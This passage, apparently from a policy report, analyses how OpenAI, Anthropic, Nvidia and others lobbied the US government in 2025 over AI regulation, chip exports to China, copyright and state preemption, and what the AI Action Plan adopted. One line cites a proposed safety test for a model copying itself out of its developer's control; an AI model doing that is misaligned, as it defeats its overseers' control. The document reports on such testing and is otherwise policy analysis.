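The partnership could have made future threat claims easier to check. Lehane proposed that the government compare American AI with that of its competitors and look for back doors in foreign models. Officials who did this regularly could measure for themselves how close China was, instead of relying on OpenAI's reading of R1.

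But companies would have had a lot of control over what the government learned. They could choose whether to take part, and would provide access only "where appropriate". Lehane described no penalty for hiding a bad result. A company could report impressive results in cyber defense, which might help it win a contract, and say nothing about a serious safety failure. Outsiders would find it hard to notice the omission because the shared information would be confidential.

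OpenAI had already agreed to share some of this information. In August 2024, it and Anthropic signed agreements giving the AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release, and neither company got relief from state laws in return. Lehane wrote that his proposal continued a tradition of such exchanges but gave no example. The closest may be a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. That law protects only the sharing and related monitoring, whereas OpenAI wanted companies that shared information to be protected from state rules on how safely they build their models.

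### Altman's two Senate hearings

In May 2023 Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee. He suggested that the government might require licensing and testing for models above a certain level of ability. When Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do if he were in charge, Altman listed three measures:

- a new agency that could grant licenses and take them away;
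- safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control;
- audits by independent experts.

Senator Dick Durbin remarked that he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them.

When Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out at that hearing that China was also doing AI research, Altman answered that there had to be some standard or set of controls with global effect. He had earlier cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent. He thought American control over the chip supply could help persuade other countries to cooperate.

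Two years later, Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on how to beat China. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. Asked how far ahead America was, Altman said it was hard to tell but "not a huge amount of time". Senator Ted Cruz then asked how harmful a heavy-handed system of prior government approval would be. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. He added that things could fall apart if American rules on training data were not competitive with those elsewhere. In 2023 he had told Senator Marsha Blackburn that creators deserve control over how others use their work.

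Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the hearing as a notable shift in posture for Altman and some other industry leaders. Altman still supported some regulation. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk, told Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, and praised outside testing. But he also told Schatz that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works. His most concrete example was the European Union, where OpenAI's new products often arrived late because of a long pre-release process.

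The two positions may be partly compatible. Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed, European-style system, which could be far broader than a license for a few very powerful models. Altman had also told Senator Mazie Hirono in 2023 that he wanted licensing because AI was heading toward artificial general intelligence, not because of what models could do at the time.

That explanation makes Altman's change of emphasis harder to understand. In his written statement for the 2025 hearing, he said OpenAI was now confident it would reach AGI during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. By his reasoning in 2023, the systems that would need a license were less than four years away, but his statement did not mention licensing.

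## Anthropic's March 2025 submission and the dispute over chip exports

On 6 March 2025, a week before OpenAI, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House science office a ten-page submission for the AI Action Plan. Like OpenAI, it warned about China and cited R1, but it didn't ask for relief from state AI laws or mention copyright. It wanted tighter limits on the AI chips that reach China, which put it in conflict with Nvidia, the seller of most of them.

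### The forecast

Anthropic told the White House that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It meant a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields, uses a computer as a person does, works alone on a task for days or weeks, and can operate laboratory equipment. It supported that date by citing "current research trajectories" and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but neither came with a calculation that officials could check.

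Anthropic's forecast for powerful AI became firmer as the company repeated it. Amodei had written in the October 2024 essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In its public summary of the submission, Anthropic cited the same essay and said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department in April, added that the first nation to build such AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the company expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026, according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

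Anthropic offered some evidence, such as the improvement in its own models and published research linking computing power to performance. This evidence is a reason to expect further progress, but it doesn't support predicting a particular year.

The best chip policy depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2027, a two-year chip shortage in China could decide who builds it first. If it arrives in 2040, Chinese companies have time to develop good chips of their own, and an American export ban might mainly encourage them to do so faster.

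### What Anthropic found in R1

Anthropic reported that R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the person asking was obviously malicious. It also wrote that R1 did not show "direct national security-relevant capabilities". Including this second finding suggests that Anthropic was not only trying to frighten officials. From these findings, it drew the modest conclusion that the government should be able to test any powerful model quickly. But it gave no figures and did not compare R1 with its own model, Claude.

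In June, Clark (2025) gave some figures in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, comparing Claude with R1 and R1-0528, the update DeepSeek released in May.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of another AI model (median) | 0.4% | 8.5% | Sonnet 3.6: 26.25%; Opus 4: 200% |
| Designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens (out of 100) | about 17 | about 22 | Sonnet 3.7: about 50; Sonnet 4: over 80 |
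| Refusals of 24 questions on biological weapons | no figure | 4 | Claude 4 models: 13 and 12 |

An experienced engineer achieved a 400% speedup on the first test. Anthropic also ran ten difficult hacking exercises, and Sonnet 3.6, from October 2024, beat R1-0528 on six of them. Clark concluded that both versions of R1 were about six months behind the American frontier when they came out. But he also reported that R1 outscored the newest Claude models on the hardest questions of one biological weapons test.

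Claude was more capable than R1 on most of these tests, but R1 refused less often. The gap in refusals was smaller than some legislators believed. Representative Haley Stevens wrote to Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, but the Claude 4 models had answered about half of the 24 questions. In *Questions for the Record*, his written reply that September, Clark (2025) repeated the correct numbers without pointing out that they contradicted her. As a safeguard beyond refusals, Anthropic also runs separate filters on conversations with its most capable models, which nobody can impose on a copy of R1 running on someone else's computer.

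Clark was blunter in person than in writing. The committee's chairman had opened the June hearing by declaring a new Cold War, so Clark had a receptive audience. He said in his opening statement that DeepSeek's models "exhibit the same risks" as American ones without the safeguards. He later added that DeepSeek did no safety work except to make its models conform to Communist Party doctrine, although his own tests showed R1-0528 refusing some weapons questions. In September he wrote that the R1 models posed no materially new national security risk, a caveat he had not given in June.

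In the September answers, Clark also made a new claim, that R1 "temporarily narrowed" the American lead from 18 months to six. He gave no source for the 18 months. "Temporarily" also doesn't fit his own results, since he estimated that R1-0528, released four months after the original R1, was still about six months behind.

Anthropic kept its test questions private, partly so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Outsiders therefore couldn't repeat the tests exactly, but R1 was free to download, so the government could run its own tests, as Clark urged it to do. That September, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that also found them behind American ones.

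### What the H20 was good for

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the US government barred sales of the H800 there. The H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the speed of the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time (148 trillion operations a second against 989 trillion). This makes it a poor choice for the initial training of a large model, but it reads from its memory faster than the H100, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350.

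A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed limits how fast the model can write. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, the H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, can produce at most about 48 tokens a second for one user, and the H20 about 57. The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because one reading of the parameters then serves all of them and arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

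Anthropic pointed out in March that reasoning models such as R1 generate a lot of text, both when they answer questions and during the reinforcement learning that improves them. This was a good argument because the export rules, written mainly around arithmetic speed, did not cover a chip that suited this newest kind of model.

Clark overstated the argument in September, after the administration had restricted the H20 and then agreed to license it. He cited an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that the H20 was 20% better than the H100 at running models and about twice as good as Huawei's Ascend 910C. The 20% matches the difference in memory speed, so it holds only when memory speed limits performance. He also claimed that H20s would let Chinese developers train and deploy leading models "in weeks rather than years". He gave no source for this, and Anthropic had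 conceded in March that the chip was worse than the H100 for initial training.

Anthropic cited press reports that Chinese companies had received about a million H20 chips, worth $12 billion, in 2024 and had ordered another 1.3 million, worth $16 billion, by early April 2025.

### The 1,700-chip threshold

Anthropic's other main target was an exception in the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 and which was due to take effect that May. The rule placed few limits on close allies and strict ones on China and other adversaries. Most other countries fell into "Tier 2", where each could import a limited number of chips. The limit was roughly 50,000 high-end chips per country, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains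 that the limit was meant to leave fewer spare chips around the world that might reach China.

Orders of fewer than about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million, needed no license and didn't count toward the country's limit. Anthropic's blog post *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) warned that smugglers could make repeated purchases just under the threshold. This was harder than the post implied, because the allowance applied to each end user for a whole calendar year and excluded sales through distributors, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a government notice to exporters. A smuggler would have needed a new front company for every order. But front companies are cheap, and 30 of them could have bought 51,000 chips, more than a country's limit.

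The notice also describes the exempt quantities as well below what the most advanced models require. That is less reassuring given DeepSeek's reported figures for V3, the base for R1, because 1,700 H100s could supply the chip-hours used to train V3 in about 68 days. One exempt order, diverted to China, might have been enough to train a model like V3. Anthropic didn't make this calculation, and it suggested leaving the choice of a new threshold to the committee of four federal agencies that reviews buyers of controlled goods.

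### Who would gain from the requests

Nvidia accused Anthropic in May 2025 of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", according to *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025). The accusation fits some of Anthropic's requests much better than others.

| Main effect | Requests |
|---|---|
| Adds burdens on Anthropic | Federal testing of powerful models; stronger security standards for AI laboratories; more disclosure about testing and security |
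| Helps the whole American industry | 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027; faster permits; classified channels with intelligence agencies; faster security clearances; making rivals' AI a top intelligence priority; wide government purchase of AI |
| Hurts competitors | Controls on the H20; a lower license-free threshold; anti-smuggling agreements with other countries; more money for enforcement |

Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, pointed out that a testing rule would change little for Anthropic, which had already let the American and British governments test Claude. Such a rule could burden smaller developers more, but it would have given Anthropic no edge over OpenAI, which had a similar agreement. Anthropic also supported mandatory tests only if evidence emerged that AI posed critical security risks. In March it requested money,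 staff and secure computers for the government's testers. Clark stressed in June that the existing tests were voluntary and left Anthropic free to release whatever it liked.

Anthropic also favored export limits on "certain model weights", a model's trained parameters. These limits would have restricted where it could store Claude, but it doesn't publish Claude's weights, so it had less to lose than a developer of open-weight models. It may not have expected such limits to go as far as they did in 2026, when the government issued an export-control order against Anthropic's own models. Just Security found it unclear why the order singled them out.

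The charge of self-interest is most convincing on government purchasing. Anthropic wanted the administration to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. Clark repeated the idea in June, when he also described Claude Gov, the company's product for national security agencies, which he said all 18 intelligence agencies were using. He also wanted agencies to buy directly from AI companies and to approve a whole family of models at once. These changes might well make government work better, but R1's test results have no bearing on whether an agency like the IRS should buy AI tools.

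The power request would have helped both Anthropic and its American rivals. Anthropic estimated that training one leading model would take five gigawatts by 2027, and proposed 50 gigawatts for the whole industry by then. That is close to the record demand on California's main grid, 52 gigawatts in September 2022. Anthropic didn't show how it got from five to 50. Seven weeks later, in a comment to the Commerce Department, it cited a projection of 50 additional gigawatts by 2030 instead of 2027. In June, Clark again gave 2027 as the date.

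The intelligence requests were more useful to the government. Classified channels would let officials warn companies about spies, and with closer study of foreign AI, officials would rely less on what American companies tell them about China. But Anthropic wrote that the intelligence collection should "support export controls", and analysts who start with a policy to support are less likely to report that it isn't working.

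Chip controls hurt Chinese developers, so every American developer gains from them. Anthropic could also gain if a ban left more chips for American buyers, though it didn't spell this out. Nvidia's chips for China compete for some of the same factory capacity as its other chips. In its April comment, Anthropic said that a chip shortage was holding American laboratories back, and Clark told the committee that the laboratories kept buying more computing power than they had planned. Anthropic also depended less on Nvidia than most of its rivals did, because its investors Amazon and Google make their own AI chips.

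Profit doesn't explain Anthropic's position on chips very well. Amodei had called for strong export controls in *The Wall Street Journal* two weeks before DeepSeek released R1. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. One of its executives told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In November Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two weeks later, Anthropic's head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that Nvidia should not be allowed to sell its better chips to China.

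### Nvidia's case for selling

Like Anthropic, Nvidia argued that America had to lead in AI and that R1 showed how strong the competition was, but it drew the opposite conclusion about chip exports. It had criticized the Diffusion Rule as misguided when the rule came out in January 2025. In a later statement, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns U.S. AI hardware export rules could backfire*, it called R1 a sign that innovation was moving quickly "with or without leading U.S. tech". Nvidia argued that customers who couldn't buy American chips would turn to Huawei.

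The argument is about software as much as chips. Nvidia said six million developers build on its platforms. If Chinese developers have to switch to Huawei, they will fix its bugs and write programs for it, and their employers will fund its next chip. Huawei could then sell a better product to the rest of the world. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Huawei was already expanding into data centers in other countries.

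R1 supports Nvidia's argument less well than the company suggested. DeepSeek trained its base model on Nvidia H800s, which Clark thought it had probably bought before the October 2023 ban. R1 therefore can't show that Chinese developers do well without American technology, or that the tighter rules had failed. For the same reason, it is weak evidence for Anthropic's claim that "DeepSeek Shows Controls Work". Nvidia's spokesperson also pointed out that China has half of the world's AI researchers, but those researchers still need chips to run their experiments.

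Anthropic's additional data was of mixed quality. It cited an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group, which found that since late 2021 American laboratories had increased the computing power behind their models fivefold each year, and Chinese laboratories threefold. Over three years, those rates produce a 125-fold increase for American laboratories and a 27-fold increase for Chinese ones. But the Chinese slowdown began almost a year before the United States first restricted AI chip exports in October 2022, so those controls can't have started it. Earlier restrictions on Huawei may have contributed.

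Anthropic also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had named the chip embargo as his main constraint and estimated that Chinese laboratories needed up to four times as much computing power to get the same result. In September, Clark described this estimate as a fourfold "compute disadvantage". Liang was mostly describing less efficient training methods and use of data. More chips could offset these inefficiencies, but the embargo had not caused them.

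The evidence on Huawei is better. Its Ascend 910C delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, though a country with plenty of electricity can tolerate that. Low output is a bigger problem. Citing testimony from Commerce Department officials, Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told the Senate subcommittee that American-designed chips probably outnumbered Chinese ones by about a hundred to one. Clark also pointed to press reports that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

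That failure suggests Huawei was not yet a full substitute in 2025, but it does not show whether the controls will make it one sooner. Thomas Mahnken, a defense analyst who testified beside Clark, supported the controls but expected China to get better over time. Anthropic can accept this because it thinks the next two or three years are the ones that matter. Nvidia's argument is strongest if the competition lasts for decades. Much of their disagreement depends on the forecast for powerful AI, which is the part of Anthropic's case that officials were least able to check.

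### Lobsters, baby bumps and later exchanges

The public dispute began when Anthropic wrote, in its April comment and blog post, that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips with live lobsters. Nvidia called these stories "tall tales" and said American companies should focus on innovation.

The smuggling did happen, as Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters* pointed out. TechSpot's *Nvidia denies chip smuggling claims involving fake pregnancies* reports that customs officers caught a woman entering China with 202 processors under a false belly, and that Hong Kong officers found 70 graphics cards in a shipment with 617 pounds of lobsters. But the processors were Intel chips for ordinary desktop computers, so that case is weak evidence of how anyone would smuggle AI servers.

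Some of Anthropic's more serious examples were also weak. It described a South Korean operation that sent China 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million. Those chips averaged about $226 each, while an H100 cost more than $20,000, so they were not the chips in dispute. A $390 million case in Singapore was more relevant because it involved servers that may have contained Nvidia's AI chips. Anthropic wrote that prosecutors there had alleged a scheme to supply DeepSeek, but the charges were for deceiving the server suppliers about the final buyer, and the link to DeepSeek came from press reports.

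Large-scale chip smuggling probably did occur. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the June hearing that an estimated 100,000 advanced AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024. The think tank that produced the estimate gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Even the low end would be several times the number DeepSeek reported using for V3.

Anthropic and Nvidia kept arguing after the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Huang told reporters in June that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called that an outrageous lie. In July Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, adopted a version of Nvidia's argument, saying the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology.

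Chhabra answered him in December, arguing that the Chinese government wants other countries to depend on China and will buy American chips only until it can make its own. Huawei's founding ambitions and Xi Jinping's speeches about self-reliance make that plausible, but sales in the meantime might still slow Huawei by taking its customers. Chhabra urged the administration to keep Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, out of China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, changed its policy so that it could approve H200 sales there case by case.

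## What the government did with the 2025 requests

OpenAI and Anthropic competed for attention with thousands of other commenters on the AI Action Plan. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that the White House science office had received 8,755 comments, and the White House later put the total above 10,000. The administration published the plan in July 2025. It adopted some of the companies' requests, ignored others, and later reversed its position on chip sales to China.

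### What other companies and outside groups wanted

Google sent its comments on the same day as OpenAI and asked for many of the same things. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), Google requested federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, fair use of copyrighted material in training, faster permits and simpler government purchasing. It warned that "we are in a global AI competition, and policy decisions will determine the outcome."

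Google used China to support a request about patents, too. It noted that US patent grants to Chinese owners had grown by more than 30% in a year, and argued that foreign companies could use wrongly granted patents to block American AI. It therefore wanted to protect a procedure for challenging patents, which is useful to any large technology company whether or not China is a threat. Google also wrote that many "legacy technologies" in government systems were an unacceptable national security risk, and suggested action against anticompetitive licensing and bundling. It named no company, but had complained to the European Commission about Microsoft's licensing terms six months earlier.

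Meta didn't publish its submission but gave a copy to the newsletter Platformer. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta spent most of the submission defending open-weight models, which it called essential for beating China. It argued that export controls on these models would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard for the rest of the world. Meta also asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use, although such an order would not bind the courts.

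Platformer observed that Meta, like OpenAI, was using DeepSeek to justify policies it had already wanted. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) supports this, since it linked Meta's open models to the "global race for AI leadership" two months before R1. Platformer also pointed out that Meta didn't mention researchers' use of its Llama models to build applications for the Chinese military.

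Microsoft made its main argument about China publicly two weeks before the deadline, when its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the Diffusion Rule's limits on chip sales to friendly countries would drive them to Chinese suppliers. Google also objected to it, while Anthropic wanted to close one of the rule's exceptions. Meyer (2025) compared the submissions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google and concluded that the companies "don't all want the same things."

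Groups outside the industry also used the argument that America is in a race with China. Just Security reports that three research and advocacy groups wanted America to stay ahead of China in open models: the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. CNAS suggested releasing altered versions of Chinese models with the censorship removed. But some outside groups asked for things the companies would not have welcomed. CDT warned that agencies could waste money on "snake oil" AI tools, and the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, wanted licensing agreements for training data. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wanted companies to meet strict security requirements in return for federal help (IFP, 2025).

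### The plan of July 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), whose main title is "Winning the Race", opens with a statement in which Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan lists recommendations to federal agencies and has no legal force of its own. The table compares the main requests with the plan's text, as reproduced in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies.

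| Request | Who made it | July 2025 plan | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Business Roundtable | Less federal AI money for states with "burdensome" rules; no call for preemption | An executive order against state laws; no act of Congress |
| Protect training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Nothing | Left to the courts |
| Faster permits and more power | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Exemptions from environmental review, federal land, a stronger grid; no 50-gigawatt target | Executive order on permits in force since July 2025 |
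| Public money for data centers | OpenAI | Better markets for renting computing power; no guarantees | Loans and purchase agreements possible under the same order |
| Tighter chip controls on China | Anthropic | Location checks and stronger enforcement; no mention of the H20 | H20 and H200 both eligible for export licenses |
| Federal model testing | Anthropic, OpenAI | Tests in partnership with developers | Still voluntary |
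| More government purchase of AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Frontier models for all staff whose work could benefit | Cheap deals since 2025; an order to stop using Anthropic in February 2026 |

The companies had the most success with their requests on government purchasing. Anthropic had wanted agencies to look for every task that AI could help with, and the White House told agencies to give frontier models to every employee who could benefit, as far as practicable. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for a dollar. The White House also said agencies should buy only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias," a condition neither company had requested. After Anthropic refused to lift certain limits on military use of its products, Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using them, and the company sued.

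The plan also included several smaller requests. The White House wanted intelligence agencies to collect and share more information on foreign frontier AI, as Anthropic had urged. It also wanted the government to compare American models with those of adversaries and look for back doors, as OpenAI had proposed. OpenAI had also proposed requiring AI companies to give public universities computing power, but the plan made this a voluntary partnership. The plan did not include OpenAI's "rated orders" for transformers and turbines.

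Meta got strong support for open models. The White House wrote that they had "geostrategic value" and that whether to release one was "fundamentally up to the developer." *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (Semafor, 2025) called this support somewhat unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. The administration also adopted the idea that America should sell its technology abroad before rivals do. It proposed export packages of chips, models and software, and in October 2025 it asked for comments on how to run the program (Federal Register, 2025).

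The plan alone is misleading on public finance, because on the day of its release Trump also signed an order on data center permits that told the Commerce Department to start offering financial support for large projects. The order listed loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements as possible forms of support, which is close to OpenAI's own list. There were political limits to such support. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might backstop the financing of the company's data centers. She withdrew the remark the same day, Altman said the company did not want such guarantees, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI.

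### State laws

Congress had refused to override state AI laws three weeks before the plan came out. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators turned the ban into a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money, but on 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort after backing out of a compromise, because she worried about children and her state's musicians. Many of the senators who voted against the ban agreed that the United States had to beat China, but that was not enough to persuade them to keep it.

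In July, the White House was more cautious on state AI laws than OpenAI or Google had been. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. But it also said Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that don't restrict innovation too much, and it did not define "prudent".

Republican leaders in the House tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill that autumn and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. He asked his advisers to draft a federal law, which the White House outlined in March 2026. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so preemption still depends on Congress or the courts. Congress had not passed a preemption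 law by early October 2026.

States passed the kind of law OpenAI had asked the federal government to block, so the company now faces more state regulation of frontier models than when it made the request. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI had urged California's governor to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had a testing agreement with the federal government, much the same exchange it had proposed in March. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December.

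### Copyright

OpenAI got public support for its position on copyright, but no new rule. The plan doesn't mention the subject, but Trump used OpenAI's argument in a speech on the day he released it, saying that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every book and article their models learn from, and that China wasn't doing so. In its March 2026 proposals, the White House said it believed that training on copyrighted material was legal, but it recognized that others disagreed and wanted the courts to decide.

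The US Copyright Office had been less favorable. In May 2025 it concluded that some training would be fair use, but that commercially using huge numbers of works to produce competing material would not, especially if the developer obtained the works illegally. Trump fired the head of the office the next day. Many people suspected a connection because of the timing, but the timing alone doesn't prove one.

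That June, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other. William Alsup accepted Anthropic's training on books but not its pirated library, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented weak evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, since a model could flood the market with competing works.

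Chhabria also rejected as "ridiculous" the claim that a ruling against AI companies would stop the technology. He reasoned that if copyrighted works are as valuable for training as the companies say, they will find a way to pay for them. That directly challenges OpenAI's prediction that the race would be "effectively over" without fair use. Chhabria did not need to estimate how much licensing would cost or how far it would slow American developers. Neither decision binds other courts, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

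### Chip sales to China

Anthropic briefly got what it wanted on the H20. In April 2025, about five weeks after its submission, the administration told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July, nine days before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. In August, Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

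The administration reversed its position on H20 sales between April and July, although Anthropic's evidence had not become weaker. One possible explanation is the administration's negotiations with Beijing over rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the H20 decision to those talks. Other possible explanations are Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's meeting with Trump a few days before the announcement and Nvidia's argument that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

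Trump went further in December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January, the Commerce Department allowed case-by-case approval, required that the chips be independently tested in the United States, and limited sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers.

Chinese officials then became an obstacle too. They had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns. In February 2026, Nvidia told investors that it had earned nothing from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in. China's resistance complicates both sides' arguments in the earlier dispute. Lutnick had hoped China would become addicted to American chips, but that won't happen if its government turns them away. Beijing may also be confident that it can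 manage with fewer of them than Anthropic thought.

### Why a match does not prove influence

The Trump administration had already decided to lighten AI regulation when companies asked for it in March 2025. On 23 January, Trump had ordered officials to write a plan to sustain American dominance in AI. The official call for comments, NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), gave the plan a second purpose, ensuring that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation." McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, a law firm's summary, describes the finished plan as mirroring many of Trump's existing aims.

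Some policies were already under way. In his last week in office, President Biden had ordered agencies to find federal land for AI data centers. In the spring of 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) asked for ideas about building them on its own sites, citing Trump's January order. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CNAS and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, all wanted better infrastructure for AI. If any one of them had stayed silent, the White House would almost certainly have written much the same section on permits.

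A policy that matches a company's request is weak evidence of influence if the government would probably have adopted it anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that the White House had a 90% chance of easing permits if it ignored OpenAI and a 95% chance if it listened. Seeing it ease permits would then multiply the odds that it listened by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. For an unusual request that the White House had a 5% chance of adopting on its own and a 30% chance of adopting after listening, the multiplier would be 6. Anthropic's request for more intelligence on foreign AI is therefore a better candidate for influence than anyone's request for faster permits, because few others are known to have asked for it. Even so, intelligence officials could easily have had the same idea.

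The companies may have shaped the administration's aims before endorsing them in writing, even though the January order came before the consultation. They had been talking to Trump's team before the consultation began. On 21 January, two days before the order, Altman stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a data center project that OpenAI and its partners said would cost up to $500 billion.

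OpenAI could not get everything it wanted by mentioning China. The plan did not cover copyright or back preemption. Officials were most willing to act where they needed no new law and had few organized opponents. Permits and purchasing met both conditions, while state legislators fought preemption and authors, publishers and film stars fought the copyright requests.

### What studies of public comments find

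Researchers have studied for decades whose comments change federal rules, with mixed results. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) cites a study by Jason and Susan Yackee, which found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and others did not. Tran and colleagues write that earlier work had found little sign of such an advantage. They also describe a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

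Tran and colleagues found that businesses' comments to 10 agencies cited fewer sources for their length than those from universities, civil society groups or trade associations. One would expect businesses to supply the most evidence if officials want data and businesses have the most influence. The team started with 13,698 comments, removed 10,452 for being under two pages long, dropped duplicates and unreadable files, and used a language model to find the citations in the rest. At equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

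Counting only company comments makes industry look less prepared than it is. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, and many of them represent those same businesses. A company can leave the legal argument to its association and send a short statement of its own. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own publications, including universities and civil society groups as well as businesses.

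Tran and colleagues did not measure whether this evidence affected officials, partly because many of the consultations never led to a regulation. Fan and Yao came closer by studying 36 sets of EPA rules and 70,075 comments. They split each proposed rule into separate requirements, matched the comments to those requirements, and checked what changed in the final version. The EPA revised 69.0% of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest.

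The gap is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because it shrank when Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rule. In that comparison, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for heavily discussed requirements (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87), so the true effect could be zero. The gap may exist because controversial rules both attract more comments and need more rewriting. Most revisions were to requirements that nobody had commented on, and requirements with at least one opponent changed about as often as those with at least one supporter.

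Commenters also differ in what they write about. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments on American rules, found that industry gave 63% of its attention to economic questions and labor unions gave 39% of theirs to safety. Individuals, the largest group, spread their comments over every subject. Officials will therefore find plenty of material from industry on what a rule would cost, but may have to search much harder for a clear public view on other subjects.

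These studies probably overstate how much the written comments mattered for the AI Action Plan. When an agency writes a binding rule, it must consider the comments, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important one. The White House had no such duty for the plan. It also published no draft, so researchers can't compare versions from before and after the comments arrived. Researchers who relied on the comment file would also have missed Huang's July meeting with Trump.

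## OpenAI's October 2025 comparison of American and Chinese power supply

Three months after the White House published its AI Action Plan, OpenAI wrote to the science office again, this time comparing American and Chinese power supply instead of AI models. In a public letter dated 27 October 2025, Lehane (2025) told the office's director, Michael Kratsios, that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Lehane called the difference an "electron gap" and warned that limits on American electricity threatened the country's lead in AI.

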